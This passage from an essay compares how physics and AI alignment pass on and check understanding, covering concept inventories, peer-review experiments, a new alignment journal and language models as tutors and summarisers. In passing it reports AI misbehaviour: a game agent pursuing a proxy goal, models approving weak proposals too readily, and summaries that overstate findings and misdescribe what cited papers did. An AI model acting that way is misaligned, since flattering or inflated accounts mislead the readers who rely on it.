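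A small group in the Soviet Union offers a better test of what people could learn from the papers. The Cold War cut them off from Western users, and they seem to have learned the diagrams entirely from publications. They became competent at one way of calculating but didn't pick up the more improvised uses that physicists elsewhere were passing on in person.

#### The same drawings, used differently

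In *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams*, Kaiser describes the diagrams as a tool that changed as a generation of physicists learned to use it. Students tended to draw them as their supervisors did, for the kinds of calculation their supervisors cared about. By the early 1950s, one could often tell from a diagram whether its author had trained at Cornell, Rochester or Columbia.

Physicists also disagreed about what the drawings meant. Some saw them as pictures of what particles do, and others only as a way to keep track of terms in a formula. As long as both groups were working on electrons and light, the disagreement hardly mattered, because they followed the same rules and got the same answers.

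Understanding why the original method worked mattered more for the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. This force is so strong that complicated diagrams don't contribute less than simple ones, so adding up the simplest few doesn't give a good answer. Anyone who understood the method could see that it would fail here. Physicists went on using the diagrams for other purposes. At Berkeley, Geoffrey Chew developed them into a programme meant to replace quantum field theory, the theory from which Dyson had derived the diagrams' rules.

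Mastering the rules didn't guarantee a correct answer either. In 1950 Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll used the diagrams to calculate a small correction to the electron's magnetism. It was one of the first large calculations published with the method, and it contained a mistake that nobody corrected until 1957. Mistakes in a student's exercise are easier to catch because somebody already knows the answer.

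### What exercises detect

Exercises can show that a student has agreed with a commentary without understanding it. But students can also solve standard exercises without understanding the idea, by finding a formula that contains the variables in the problem.

In 1992 the physics educators David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a test intended to catch such students. Its questions are multiple-choice and need no calculation. One is about the forces that a heavy truck and a small car exert on each other when they collide. The forces are equal, but many students answer that the truck exerts the greater one.

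The wrong options came from students. For an earlier test, on which much of the inventory is based, Hestenes and Ibrahim Halloun asked students to answer in their own words, then used the most common mistakes as options. A student with a misconception will therefore often find it among the options, phrased in a way that sounds right to them, and can choose it without getting stuck or guessing. This lets the test reveal coherent misreadings, which readers can easily miss when they write summaries for themselves.

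Eric Mazur, who taught physics at Harvard, gave his students an early version of the test and expected them to find it easy. One student asked whether to answer as Mazur had taught them or according to their own way of thinking about these things. Mazur later put two questions about electric circuits in the same exam. His students did better at calculating currents with a standard method than at saying which bulbs would get brighter when someone closed a switch.

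Practice on standard problems may not fix this. In 2002 Eunsook Kim and Sung-Jae Pak reported on 27 Korean university students who had solved an average of about 1,500 physics problems while preparing for university. Many still had the usual misconceptions, and the number of problems they had solved had little relation to how well they understood the concepts.

#### Hake's comparison

Richard Hake, a physicist at Indiana University, used the inventory and its predecessor to compare ways of teaching. He collected results from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students, who took a test at the start of the course and again at the end. For each course he calculated the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

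g = (final score − initial score) / (100 − initial score)

where the scores are class averages in per cent. He published the comparison in 1998.

| Type of course | Courses | Students | Average g | Standard deviation between courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 14 | 2,084 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Interactive | 48 | 4,458 | 0.48 | 0.14 |

The traditional courses relied on lectures, laboratory work with prescribed steps, and exams with standard problems. In the interactive courses, students regularly worked on conceptual questions in class and got immediate feedback from each other or the teacher. A class that answered 40% of the questions correctly at the start would typically finish at about 54% in a traditional course and 69% in an interactive one.

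Teachers chose whether to send Hake their results, and those who tried new methods may have been unusually keen. Some may also have taught to the test. But in a 2014 meta-analysis of 225 studies in science, engineering and mathematics, Scott Freeman and colleagues also found that active teaching raised scores on examinations and concept tests, by about half a standard deviation.

Without the test, the difference between the two kinds of course would have gone unnoticed, because teachers in the traditional courses could see that their students were passing.

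### An inventory question for alignment

Here is an example of such a question for "inner misalignment", the problem of a trained system pursuing the wrong goal. It is based on an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues.

An AI system learns to play a video game in which it is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin is at the far right. In a new level, the coin is somewhere else, and the system avoids every obstacle, runs past the coin and stops at the right-hand wall. Is the system inner misaligned?

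- A. No, because the designers rewarded the wrong thing.
- B. No, because the system isn't good enough at the game.
- C. Yes, because it learned to go right instead of learning to get the coin.
- D. The description doesn't give enough information to tell.

Someone who chooses A has probably confused inner misalignment with reward hacking, but here the system gets no reward for reaching the wall. Someone who chooses B has overlooked how well the system plays.

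The answer is D under the original definition of "inner alignment", although C looks right and many researchers would choose it. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that introduced the term, applied it only to systems that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search possible actions or plans for ones that score well on some objective of their own. This system might do that, or it might just have a habit of running right. A test that marked D wrong would therefore fail some of the people who had read the paper most carefully.

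Hestenes and his colleagues didn't have this problem, since no physicist thinks the truck exerts the greater force. One solution is to add "as Hubinger and colleagues define it" to the question. People who prefer the looser usage can then agree that the answer is D. But the question now tests whether someone has understood one paper. A researcher could get it wrong and still understand what their colleagues mean by the term.

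The wrong answers would also have to come from real readers. If one newcomer in ten has a particular misreading, a test writer who asks 30 of them to answer in their own words has a 96% chance of seeing it. With a dozen readers, the chance is 72%. Few alignment posts have 30 careful readers whom anyone could question, but a course that sets the same reading for several groups could easily have that many.

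### Alignment's interpreters

Rohin Shah, who started the Alignment Newsletter in 2018 as a doctoral student at Berkeley, was one of the main interpreters of alignment research for several years. The newsletter came out most weeks and summarised new papers and posts. Shah's opinion usually followed each summary under its own label, so readers could see whether Shah was describing an idea or disagreeing with it. The newsletter stopped appearing regularly in 2022.

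In the same year Wentworth published *Call For Distillers*, a request for people to take up explaining other researchers' technical work. Three other researchers later distilled Wentworth's own work at length. The post is listed first on the Alignment Forum's page on the subject, *Distillation & Pedagogy* (2020), edited by Raemon. The page lists about 30 posts, including guides to a mathematical theory called infra-Bayesianism and to an ambitious alignment plan by the researcher known as Davidad. Several of the posts explain someone else's idea, so a reader can compare the explanation with the original.

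The most ambitious attempt was Distill, a machine learning journal co-founded by Olah and Carter, who popularised the term "research debt". Its articles let readers change a method's settings and see the effect. Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, reports that each article needed a subject specialist, a web developer and a visualisation expert. Distill went on indefinite hiatus in 2021 after about five years, largely because of burnout, and by 2025 it had no successor.

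Oderinwale suggests that future projects share reusable parts, so authors don't have to build each explanation from scratch, and invite readers to help. But making it easy to contribute may not be enough. Most papers on alphaXiv, a site where anyone can comment on a research paper, have no comments.

Cambridge students paid Routh directly for coaching because their rank in the Tripos affected their careers. The young physicists who learned Feynman's diagrams could soon publish calculations that had been impractical before. Someone who distils an alignment paper provides a public service that is harder to charge for, because anyone can use the result without paying. The people who benefit most may be students who haven't entered the field yet and couldn't pay anyway.

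### Courses, coding exercises and textbooks

Newcomers to alignment can now start with a course instead of scattered posts. Richard Ngo designed an early version of one, AGI Safety Fundamentals, in which small groups read set texts and discuss them each week with a facilitator. BlueDot Impact took it over and has since run several courses that grew out of it. The discussions let a facilitator notice when a participant has misread a text, unless the facilitator has misread it in the same way.

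ARENA, a training programme for alignment engineers, has put its coding curriculum online for free. Learners build a small language model, look for the mechanisms inside it, and train systems by reinforcement learning. Many of the exercises come with short programs that test the learner's code. These exercises are probably the closest thing alignment has to the problems at the end of a physics chapter, but they cover only the parts of the field that people can turn into code. A learner can pass all of them and still be unable to explain why a system might behave well only while it is being watched.

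AI safety also has textbooks. The 2024 *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, draws heavily on safety engineering, the study of complex systems and theories of collective action. The *AI Safety Atlas*, an online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, gives more of its space to technical alignment problems, with separate chapters on badly specified rewards and on goals that generalise wrongly. Students who learned from different books might describe the field's central problem quite differently.

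Evaluations of these courses have relied mainly on participants' ratings of their own confidence and on whether they went on to work in the field, both weak evidence of understanding. Nobody seems to have published results from a tested concept inventory given before and after an alignment course, so there is no way to calculate anything like Hake's g for one. Course organisers could start by writing questions about a single concept with a fairly settled definition, such as the orthogonality thesis, and include the forecast as one of the wrong answers.

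### When teaching fixes an idea too early

A good textbook spreads its author's mistakes as effectively as everything else in it. If a popular textbook's author mistook the orthogonality thesis for a forecast, thousands of students would learn that misreading and confirm it to one another. Someone who then read Bostrom correctly might seem to be wrong.

Even a harmless early choice can be hard to undo. Raemon's page quotes Olah and Carter's example that an object with extra electrons has a negative charge. Franklin chose which charge to call positive about 150 years before anyone discovered the electron. Physics students still have to learn that electrons flow opposite to the current.

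According to Physics World, Cambridge mathematicians stayed loyal to Newton's version of calculus and its notation through the eighteenth century, which isolated them from work elsewhere in Europe. Reformers brought in Continental methods only between about 1815 and 1825.

The later Tripos training had gaps too. According to SIAM News, Cambridge mathematicians read Einstein's special theory of relativity as an addition to their own electronic theory of matter. General relativity was harder for them because it used mathematics that wasn't in the Tripos. The astrophysicist Arthur Eddington then wrote a report and books on the theory and taught courses on it, and it entered the curriculum and the examination. Garber, drawing on Warwick, also warns that a specialty can vanish without anyone refuting it, simply because people stop teaching it and setting questions on it. In alignment, an approach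 that's missing from the main courses could disappear in the same way.

A textbook can limit the damage by teaching disagreements as part of the subject. For inner alignment, it could give both definitions, list who uses each, and set the question about the coin once for each definition, with different answers. Students would learn that the term is unsettled, which is more useful than a definition they will have to unlearn. Teaching would be less simple, and beginners may find two definitions harder than one.

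### Explanation or results?

The histories of Maxwell's theory and Feynman's diagrams partly support the critics of the label "preparadigmatic", who think alignment needs productive results more than further explanation. Hertz's experiments with electromagnetic waves convinced physicists who had found Maxwell's *Treatise* impenetrable, and young theorists adopted Feynman's diagrams because they could calculate with them. The theorists did not wait for agreement on what the diagrams meant, and physicists still disagreed about it twenty years later.

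But the results also depended on explanation. Feynman already had his method at the Pocono meeting, but physicists there couldn't use it until Dyson had written out the rules and people he had taught were showing others how to apply them. Hertz needed an account of Maxwell's theory that he could turn into an experiment, and he got it from Helmholtz. Heaviside's four equations made it much easier to calculate and to notice a mistake like Thomson's, though they didn't add a new force or particle.

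These explanations enabled readers to do something new, which many summaries of alignment ideas do not. Dyson's readers could calculate how an electron scatters. A distiller of an alignment idea could aim for the same thing by ending with a problem that the idea helps to solve, and by trying the problem on someone who has read only the distillation. Some ideas may not have such a problem yet. The critics' advice is most persuasive for those ideas, because a clearer account would still leave readers with no way to find out whether they can use the idea.

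## What peer review catches and misses

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, it usually asks two or more other researchers to criticise the draft. These reviewers look for errors and judge whether the work is important enough to publish. Their reports can also show the author how a careful reader misunderstood the paper. A reviewer can do one of these jobs well and the others badly, so a paper may pass review even if its reviewers didn't understand it.

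### Planted errors

Researchers have measured how many errors reviewers find by planting some in papers. In a trial published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues sent three papers, one after another, to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Each paper contained nine major and five minor planted errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. Some reviewers then received training, which made little difference. The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0.

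Journals normally use several reviewers per paper. If each one independently finds 29% of the major errors (2.58 out of nine), three reviewers together will find about 64%. The real figure is probably lower, because reviewers, like mentors, tend to notice the same errors. In Schroter's trial, they most often noticed that patients had been assigned to treatments in a biased way.

In a 1998 study, William Baxt and colleagues gave reviewers for an emergency medicine journal an invented trial of a migraine treatment, with errors planted in it. Of the 203 who replied, 68% didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. Of the planted errors, this one comes closest to testing understanding, because anyone who had followed the argument should have noticed it.

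Reviewers also seem to read less critically when a study has a positive result. Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues reported a test of this in 2010. They wrote two versions of an invented surgical study, with identical methods and the same five errors. The treatment worked in one version and made no difference in the other. Reviewers for two orthopaedic journals found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other.

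Most planted errors are flaws in method, and a reviewer with a good checklist could find many of them without understanding the paper's main idea. To test whether reviewers understand the idea, an editor would have to plant a misreading of it, such as experiments that treat the orthogonality thesis as a forecast. Nobody seems to have run a trial like that.

### Would another committee agree?

Judgements of importance are harder to test because there are no known correct answers, but conference organisers can check whether two sets of reviewers agree. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. Both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101, but they disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Two committees that accepted the same numbers of papers at random would have disagreed on 39%. Each committee rejected about half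 of the papers that the other accepted.

The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed about 23% of them. The organisers estimated that rerunning the whole process would change about half the list of accepted papers, as in the earlier experiment.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had run the 2014 experiment, later counted citations to the papers. Reviewers' scores correlated with citations among rejected papers that came out elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

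Reviewers may disagree partly because some of them misread the paper, but people who know a paper very well also disagree about its value. In a survey of authors at the 2021 conference, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time, roughly as often as authors' rankings conflicted with the committees' decisions. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that an author's idea is confused, and an acceptance is weak evidence that the reviewers could explain it.

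### The Bogdanov affair

Reviewers sometimes approve work they can't follow. In 2001 and 2002 the twin brothers Igor and Grichka Bogdanov, known in France as television presenters, published several papers on the very beginning of the universe. The papers appeared in physics journals including *Classical and Quantum Gravity* and *Annals of Physics*. The University of Burgundy had also awarded both brothers doctorates. In October 2002 a rumour spread among physicists that the work was a hoax, meant to show that reviewers would accept nonsense if it used the right vocabulary. The brothers insisted it was serious.

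Physicists who read the papers closely found sentences that used real technical terms but didn't connect into an argument. A few claims were clear enough to check. For example, the brothers wrote that the plane in which a Foucault pendulum swings is aligned with the initial singularity, the starting point of the universe. The mathematical physicist John Baez objected that the Big Bang happened everywhere, so a pendulum can't line up with it.

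Roman Jackiw of MIT had approved Igor's thesis, although he found many points in it that he didn't understand. He told the New York Times that it showed some originality and some familiarity with the jargon, which was all he asked. Ignatios Antoniadis, who had supported Grichka's thesis, said he had read it quickly and indulgently and had been completely wrong. Another physicist, Eli Hawkins, reviewed one of the brothers' papers for a different journal and recommended rejecting it, complaining that it was hard to tell where one error ended and the next began.

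The editors of *Classical and Quantum Gravity* agreed afterwards that they shouldn't have published the paper, but they didn't retract it. A few physicists thought the work contained real, if very speculative, ideas. Some critics took the affair as evidence that nobody in the most speculative areas of theoretical physics could tell sense from nonsense any more, while others blamed a handful of careless reviewers. We can't tell who was right from a few accepted papers, because nobody knows how many similar ones reviewers rejected.

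A reviewer who doesn't understand a paper may assume they lack the background knowledge. That is often true, and admitting it can be embarrassing, so it is easiest to check the parts they do understand and approve the rest. Many machine learning conferences make this harder by asking reviewers to summarise a paper before criticising it. The summary also lets the author correct misunderstandings. But a reviewer in a hurry can write a passable summary from the abstract, and some presumably do.

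### Comments, votes and the annual review

Much alignment research first appears on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers comment and vote without waiting for an editor. A good objection can arrive within hours, from someone an editor would never have thought to ask. Votes are harder to interpret than comments, because the total doesn't show whether readers voted for a post because they checked its argument, liked its conclusion or had fun reading it.

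LessWrong has also run an annual review since 2019. Users nominate posts that are at least a year old, write reviews of them and vote on which have held up. The delay gives people time to try using an idea and to notice if nobody has used it.

*Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* quotes several reviews, including some of a post called "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", which asks what people could build with a trillion times more computing power. One reviewer thought the question was important but found the examples "too fun for their own good", and wanted a version that concentrated on outcomes. The reviews also raised questions about what one of the imagined systems could do, and how the extra computing power would produce those abilities. A reader could enjoy the post and believe they had followed it without noticing that they couldn't answer these questions. Adam Shimi, Joe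 Collman and a reviewer called Gyrodiot had already reviewed the post at much greater length in 2021, as part of a separate attempt at in-depth peer review.

The organisers of the Alignment Journal, a new journal for the field, complain that work on the forums often gets no deep expert review unless it is among the most popular. Even popular posts may not get it. In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord published a widely read post on how efficiently AI companies can improve their models by reinforcement learning. He had estimated the figures by eye from charts whose axes the companies had partly hidden. Six months later nobody had independently audited that chain of estimates, according to The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026). At least one critic had attacked the wider argument, which is quicker than checking somebody else's chart readings.

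### Building a journal

The Alignment Journal grew out of the proceedings of ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment. The first volume contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months. Each submitting author had to review two other papers, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise, as Proceedings of ILIAD (2025) acknowledges.

The organisers tried a different system for the next conference, ODYSSEY, held in August 2025. They offered reviewers $200 for a useful report and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper and its weaknesses that appears beside the author's abstract. The total came to about $850 per paper. The organisers had feared arguments between authors and reviewers over the reviewer abstracts, but there were very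 few. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors' replies.

The trial had no comparison group, so the organisers can't say whether payment produced better reports. They described the results before they had paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme. Nobody planted errors or tested whether readers understood a paper better after reading a reviewer abstract.

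For the journal itself they proposed higher fees. Reviewers would earn $100 for a report plus $20 for each page of the paper, and excellent work would double that amount. They would also get $100 for each week a report came in early and $300 for writing the abstract. An excellent reviewer of a 20-page paper who finished two weeks early and wrote the abstract would earn $1,500. Reviewers could also ask the author questions before writing a full report, so that they wouldn't spend days criticising something the author never meant.

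The organisers considered a stronger safeguard proposed by Kim and colleagues in 2025. Reviewers would first release only their summary, the paper's strengths and any clarifying questions. Authors would rate how well the reviewer had understood the paper, and only then see the criticisms and the score. Otherwise, an author who has just read a harsh verdict may report a disagreement as a misunderstanding. The Alignment Journal called the idea intriguing but probably not worth the trouble for a new journal. That seems a pity, since this is one of the few proposals that would measure whether reviewers had understood the paper.

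*The Alignment Journal* opened to all submissions on October 22, 2026 (MacKinlay, Murfet et al., 2026). A copy of its home page from around that time lists four papers under review and none published. Anyone can volunteer to review a listed paper. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three, and two papers had none. It is too early to judge the scheme, but the shortage suggests that finding willing experts will be hard even when reviewers are paid.

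Many alignment papers will never go through this process. The Alignment Journal says it will normally turn away benchmark papers, essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and interpretability results with no formal claim about what such findings can establish. Its editors want claims that would still matter if a particular model or dataset disappeared, including conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong", and they welcome refutations of published results.

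### What a reviewer abstract adds

The organisers published three reviewer abstracts from ODYSSEY next to the authors' own. Each reviewer abstract contains something a reader could easily have got wrong from the author's abstract.

Aryeh Brill's paper models how an AI system of limited size might divide its capacity between specialised and general skills. Brill writes in the abstract that general capabilities "emerge abruptly" once a system is large enough. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, ruled out a possible misreading, that this explains why neural networks sometimes acquire an ability suddenly during training. Nothing in Brill's model learns, and the jump appears only when one compares the best possible division of capacity at different sizes. Saurous added that the paper doesn't explain why so many general circuits appear at once, and that nobody yet knows which values of the model's parameters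 are realistic.

Abram Demski's paper is about updateless decision theory, which roughly recommends acting on the plan that would have looked best before you learned anything about your situation. The abstract mainly lists earlier work and describes the new proof technique. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, thought Demski's more significant contribution might be a definition of a "fair" decision problem, one that penalises a theory only for the decisions it recommends. The abstract doesn't mention fairness. Herrmann also explained the framework's limits. It assumes that copies of an agent can recognise each other and coordinate, and it treats two copies that see different things in the same way as one agent that might see either. That suits updateless theories but not their rivals. Authors often leave out such limits, and a newcomer would need a good deal of background to work them out.

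The third paper, by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, concerns neural networks with random weights. They propose a type of network for testing a "no-coincidence conjecture" but don't say in the abstract what the conjecture is. The anonymous reviewer explained that, according to the conjecture, if a network has a certain very unlikely property, such as never giving an all-negative output, there should be a concise explanation of why. The reviewer also called the main theorem a fairly straightforward extension of known results.

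But this reviewer abstract also contains a mistake. According to Dunbar and Aaronson, a wide random network gives nearly independent outputs exactly when its activation function, the function each artificial neuron applies to its input, is nonlinear and has an average of zero. The reviewer left out "nonlinear". The function f(x) = x has an average of zero, but a network that uses it gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so its outputs aren't independent. Someone who understands the theorem would soon catch the mistake, but a newcomer who read only the reviewer's version would learn something false.

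Readers can check their understanding by writing their own summary first and then comparing it with both abstracts. Where the abstracts differ, the paper should show which is right, as it would here. An author's acceptance of a reviewer abstract is weaker evidence than a confirmed restatement, because authors don't have to endorse the abstract. They can ask for changes, and withdraw the paper if they still find the abstract unacceptable, but an author who wants to be published may let a small misreading stand.

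### Honest criticism and outside reviewers

A public discussion between author and reviewer would contain much more than a few paragraphs of summary, but reviewers may be less frank in public. The field is small, and a junior researcher might be reviewing someone who could later hire them. As a compromise, the journal keeps reviewers anonymous and the discussion private during review. If the paper is accepted, the journal publishes the reviewers' names by default.

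Trials at medical journals suggest that making reviewers sign their reports has little effect on quality. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues sent BMJ reviewers a paper with eight planted weaknesses. The reviewers commented on two on average, and neither having to sign nor knowing who the authors were made a difference. In a 1999 trial by Susan van Rooyen and colleagues, identifying reviewers to authors didn't change the quality of reports either, but reviewers who were told they would be identified were more likely to decline to review (35% compared with 23%). A journal on alignment theory would find it harder than BMJ to replace reviewers who decline.

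Keeping the discussion private can also keep an author's useful replies from readers. John Wentworth answered the reviewers of his theorems in a public comment, so every reader could learn from it. Under one version of the journal's plan, reviewers could publish their own side of the discussion but not the author's, so a reply like his might reach readers only if someone included its substance in the paper or the reviewer abstract.

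Choosing reviewers is also difficult. Someone outside the field may not notice that a paper has misrepresented an idea, much as some of the social scientists in Harry Collins's test couldn't pick out the specialists. But specialists may share the author's unstated assumptions or misreading. They also seldom find out whether their verdicts were right, which makes it hard to develop reliable intuition. *Proceedings of ILIAD* reports that some academics outside the field think alignment researchers are sloppy and reinvent existing work, while some alignment researchers think academics are slow and avoid the hard problems.

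The journal intends to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines as well as from alignment, and its editors will usually invite at most one reviewer the author suggested. Editors could also ask a specialist whether the paper describes earlier ideas correctly, and ask an outsider to mark each step that depends on something the paper doesn't state. If the outsider can't restate the main claim, that suggests a problem with the paper, even if the specialist found it clear.

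### A code for alignment research

In July 2026 Navaie proposed a code of practice for the field. Researchers would have to share their methods and data, report failures, match the strength of their claims to the evidence, and have important results checked independently. They would also have to store their materials so that they last, invite others to try to break their results, and keep a list of what remains uncertain. Reviewers would score a paper from 0 to 2 on each principle. In a small test on three papers, two people gave the same score 83% of the time.

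The eighth principle is "epistemic hygiene" in the list of obligations, where it covers habits such as labelling conjectures and appointing a devil's advocate. In the scoring guide it has become "decision relevance", and authors earn points for stating what a result does and doesn't imply and when people can rely on it. Both would help readers avoid misunderstandings, but only the second affects a paper's score.

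The reader who mistakes the orthogonality thesis for a forecast and tests it by measuring the goals of fifty trained models could register the plan in advance, publish all the code, report every failure and list the uncertainties in the measurements. A second team could repeat the experiment and get the same numbers. The paper would score well on most of the principles, but it still wouldn't test Bostrom's thesis. The requirement to say what the result doesn't imply might expose the mistake, if the author thought hard enough or a reviewer knew the thesis well. The other principles would mainly expose missing documentation.

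The code also sets the fewest requirements for the work that is easiest to misread. Obligations increase with the stakes, so someone using a result to justify releasing an AI system would normally have to meet all eight principles. For early conceptual work, the author need only label conjectures, keep a simple list of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid burdening people who have new ideas, but a conceptual post has no experiment to repeat, so readers have little besides its wording to help them understand it.

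Documentation does make some mistakes easier to find, including one in the proposal itself. Navaie tried the scoring guide on eight well-known papers and concluded that independent verification scored near zero in every group. But in the published table, the average was 0 only for the two papers on red-teaming. It was 0.75 for the four on learning from human preferences, and 1 each for the interpretability paper and the robustness paper. Readers can find this mismatch because Navaie published the scores, but only if they compare the table with the text.

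The code would expose misunderstanding better if it also required a restatement check by someone outside the author's team, published with the author's corrections. Even an author of early conceptual work could probably do this, and later readers would have at least one documented misreading to compare with their own reading.

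## AI systems as tutors and checkers

Few authors publish corrected restatements, and many readers don't know anyone who could check theirs. But anyone can paste a text into a language model and ask for a paraphrase to compare with their own, questions about cases the text leaves out, counterexamples, and any steps in a proof that don't seem to follow.

If a model gives n = 2 as a counterexample to a theorem, the reader can work out that case, and if it flags a step in a proof as incomplete, the reader can try to fill it in. A model's paraphrase of an idea is harder to check, because judging whether it is faithful requires the understanding that the reader is unsure of having.

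### Explaining and examining

Suppose the reader who mistakes the orthogonality thesis for a forecast asks a model to explain it. The model correctly answers that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. The reader reads "could" as "probably will", decides they thought this all along, and becomes more confident. They have also learned better wording, so their next paraphrase will sound more convincing.

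Explanations can therefore make an easy check useless. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 readers understood a post, and 90% of those 60 passed the check. Suppose the other 40 read a model's explanation and still misunderstand the post, but 90% of them now pass too. Then 54 of the 90 readers who pass understood the post, which is 60%, the same share as among all 100 readers.

The reader could instead ask the model to test their understanding. They paste in the text, ask for questions whose answers depend on how the text is read, and write down their own answers before seeing the model's. If the forecaster answers that kind AI systems would refute the orthogonality thesis, for example, the model can point to the wording that shows why they wouldn't. This reduces false passes only if the questions distinguish between readings that people hold. People have argued about the orthogonality thesis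 online for over a decade, so the model's training data probably includes the usual misreadings, but for a post from last month the model has to predict the misreadings without such examples.

Asking a model "Have I got this right?" is riskier, because models tend to approve too easily. In one set of tests, models rated most weak machine learning proposals as sound. When they were told to be harsh, they rejected most of the good ones too. A reader can instead give the model two unsigned summaries, their own and one that differs on the point they are least sure of, and ask which fits the text better.

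Models can also undermine the restatement check. If a model writes the restatement and the author approves it, the author has checked the model's reading rather than the reader's. The editors of the Alignment Journal argued against having authors rate how well reviewers understood their papers, partly because they thought reviewers could probably game such a test with a language model.

### How faithful the summaries are

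*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for summaries that turned a finding about particular people into a general claim, moved it from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. For example, one abstract reported that a procedure for patients at risk of losing a limb "was safe and could be performed successfully", which DeepSeek's summary changed to "a safe and effective treatment option".

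Peters and Chin-Yee found that, when summarising research articles, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, while Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. For articles that experts had also summarised for a medical newsletter, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (odds ratio 4.85, 95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary.

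Some of these changes are harmless. The study counted writing that coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats, where the abstract had "did not", as a change, and it didn't assess whether the broader claims were true. But a model that turned Bostrom's "could" into "will" would be making the same kind of change, and its reader would get the forecast directly from the model.

More recent models still have trouble with faithfulness. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to rank human-written summaries against those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models, without knowing who or what had written each one. The human summaries ranked above each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but slightly lower than GPT's and Claude's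 for coherence. A coherent but less faithful summary can mislead readers, who tend to take ease of reading as a sign that they have understood. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a smaller study of clinical-trial summaries, the most serious fault was claims with no support in the source, though only one person did the scoring.

In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested six stronger models released since then on a task closer to that of someone reading about a new idea. He took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers that appeared after the models' training. Each model searched for earlier work, with the paper that answered the question excluded, and wrote an ordinary answer about whether anyone had studied the question. In a fresh session, he gave the same model the papers it had found and required a yes-or-no answer.

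GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. All six models showed a gap of 30 to 90 percentage points between their judgements and their ordinary answers. They usually acknowledged that a question was open but described related work as having answered most of it. In a wider comparison of 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps.

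The models also exaggerated what particular papers had done. They claimed 43 times that a cited paper fully or almost fully answered one of the 40 questions, and 34 of these claims were wrong. When Zyskind had them check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

A model might similarly describe a new alignment idea as a version of an older one, and a reader who had already confused the two would take this as confirmation. It may help to start a new session and ask, for one older source at a time, whether it already contains the new idea and, if not, what is missing. When Zyskind assembled answers from separate judgements and checks like these, the rate at which Astra clearly reported open questions rose from 8% to 95%.

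### What students learn from AI tutors

A faithful explanation may still teach very little. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. The students came from about fifty classrooms and had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others also had either GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints and held back the answers.

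Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than with textbooks and notes alone, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reported that on a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than students who had never had access to either program. The GPT Tutor group did about as well as those students. In surveys, students who had used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and students who had used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

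GPT Tutor did less harm partly because teachers had given it the correct solutions and advice about common mistakes. Greg Kestin and colleagues also gave solutions to their tutor in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). They taught 194 Harvard physics students one topic in an active-learning class and another at home with the tutor, swapping the topics between two groups. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in class, typically in less time. For a new alignment idea, there may be no worked solutions or known mistakes to give a tutor.

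Models can sometimes write the worked solutions that learners study. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a 2024 experiment with 274 participants. People who had ChatGPT's worked solutions to mathematics problems improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who had no help. The gains from human tutors' solutions did not differ significantly from the gains from ChatGPT's. The researchers expected this approach to work in subjects where a model scores well on tests, but young fields have few such tests.

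How students use an AI tutor may matter more than which model it runs on. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference between platforms or model versions. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) reports that an AI mentor can help students manage their own learning if it refuses to do the work for them and keeps asking about their strategy. However, *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues, from older research on fluency, that students may give high ratings to features that undermine learning, such as immediate answers.

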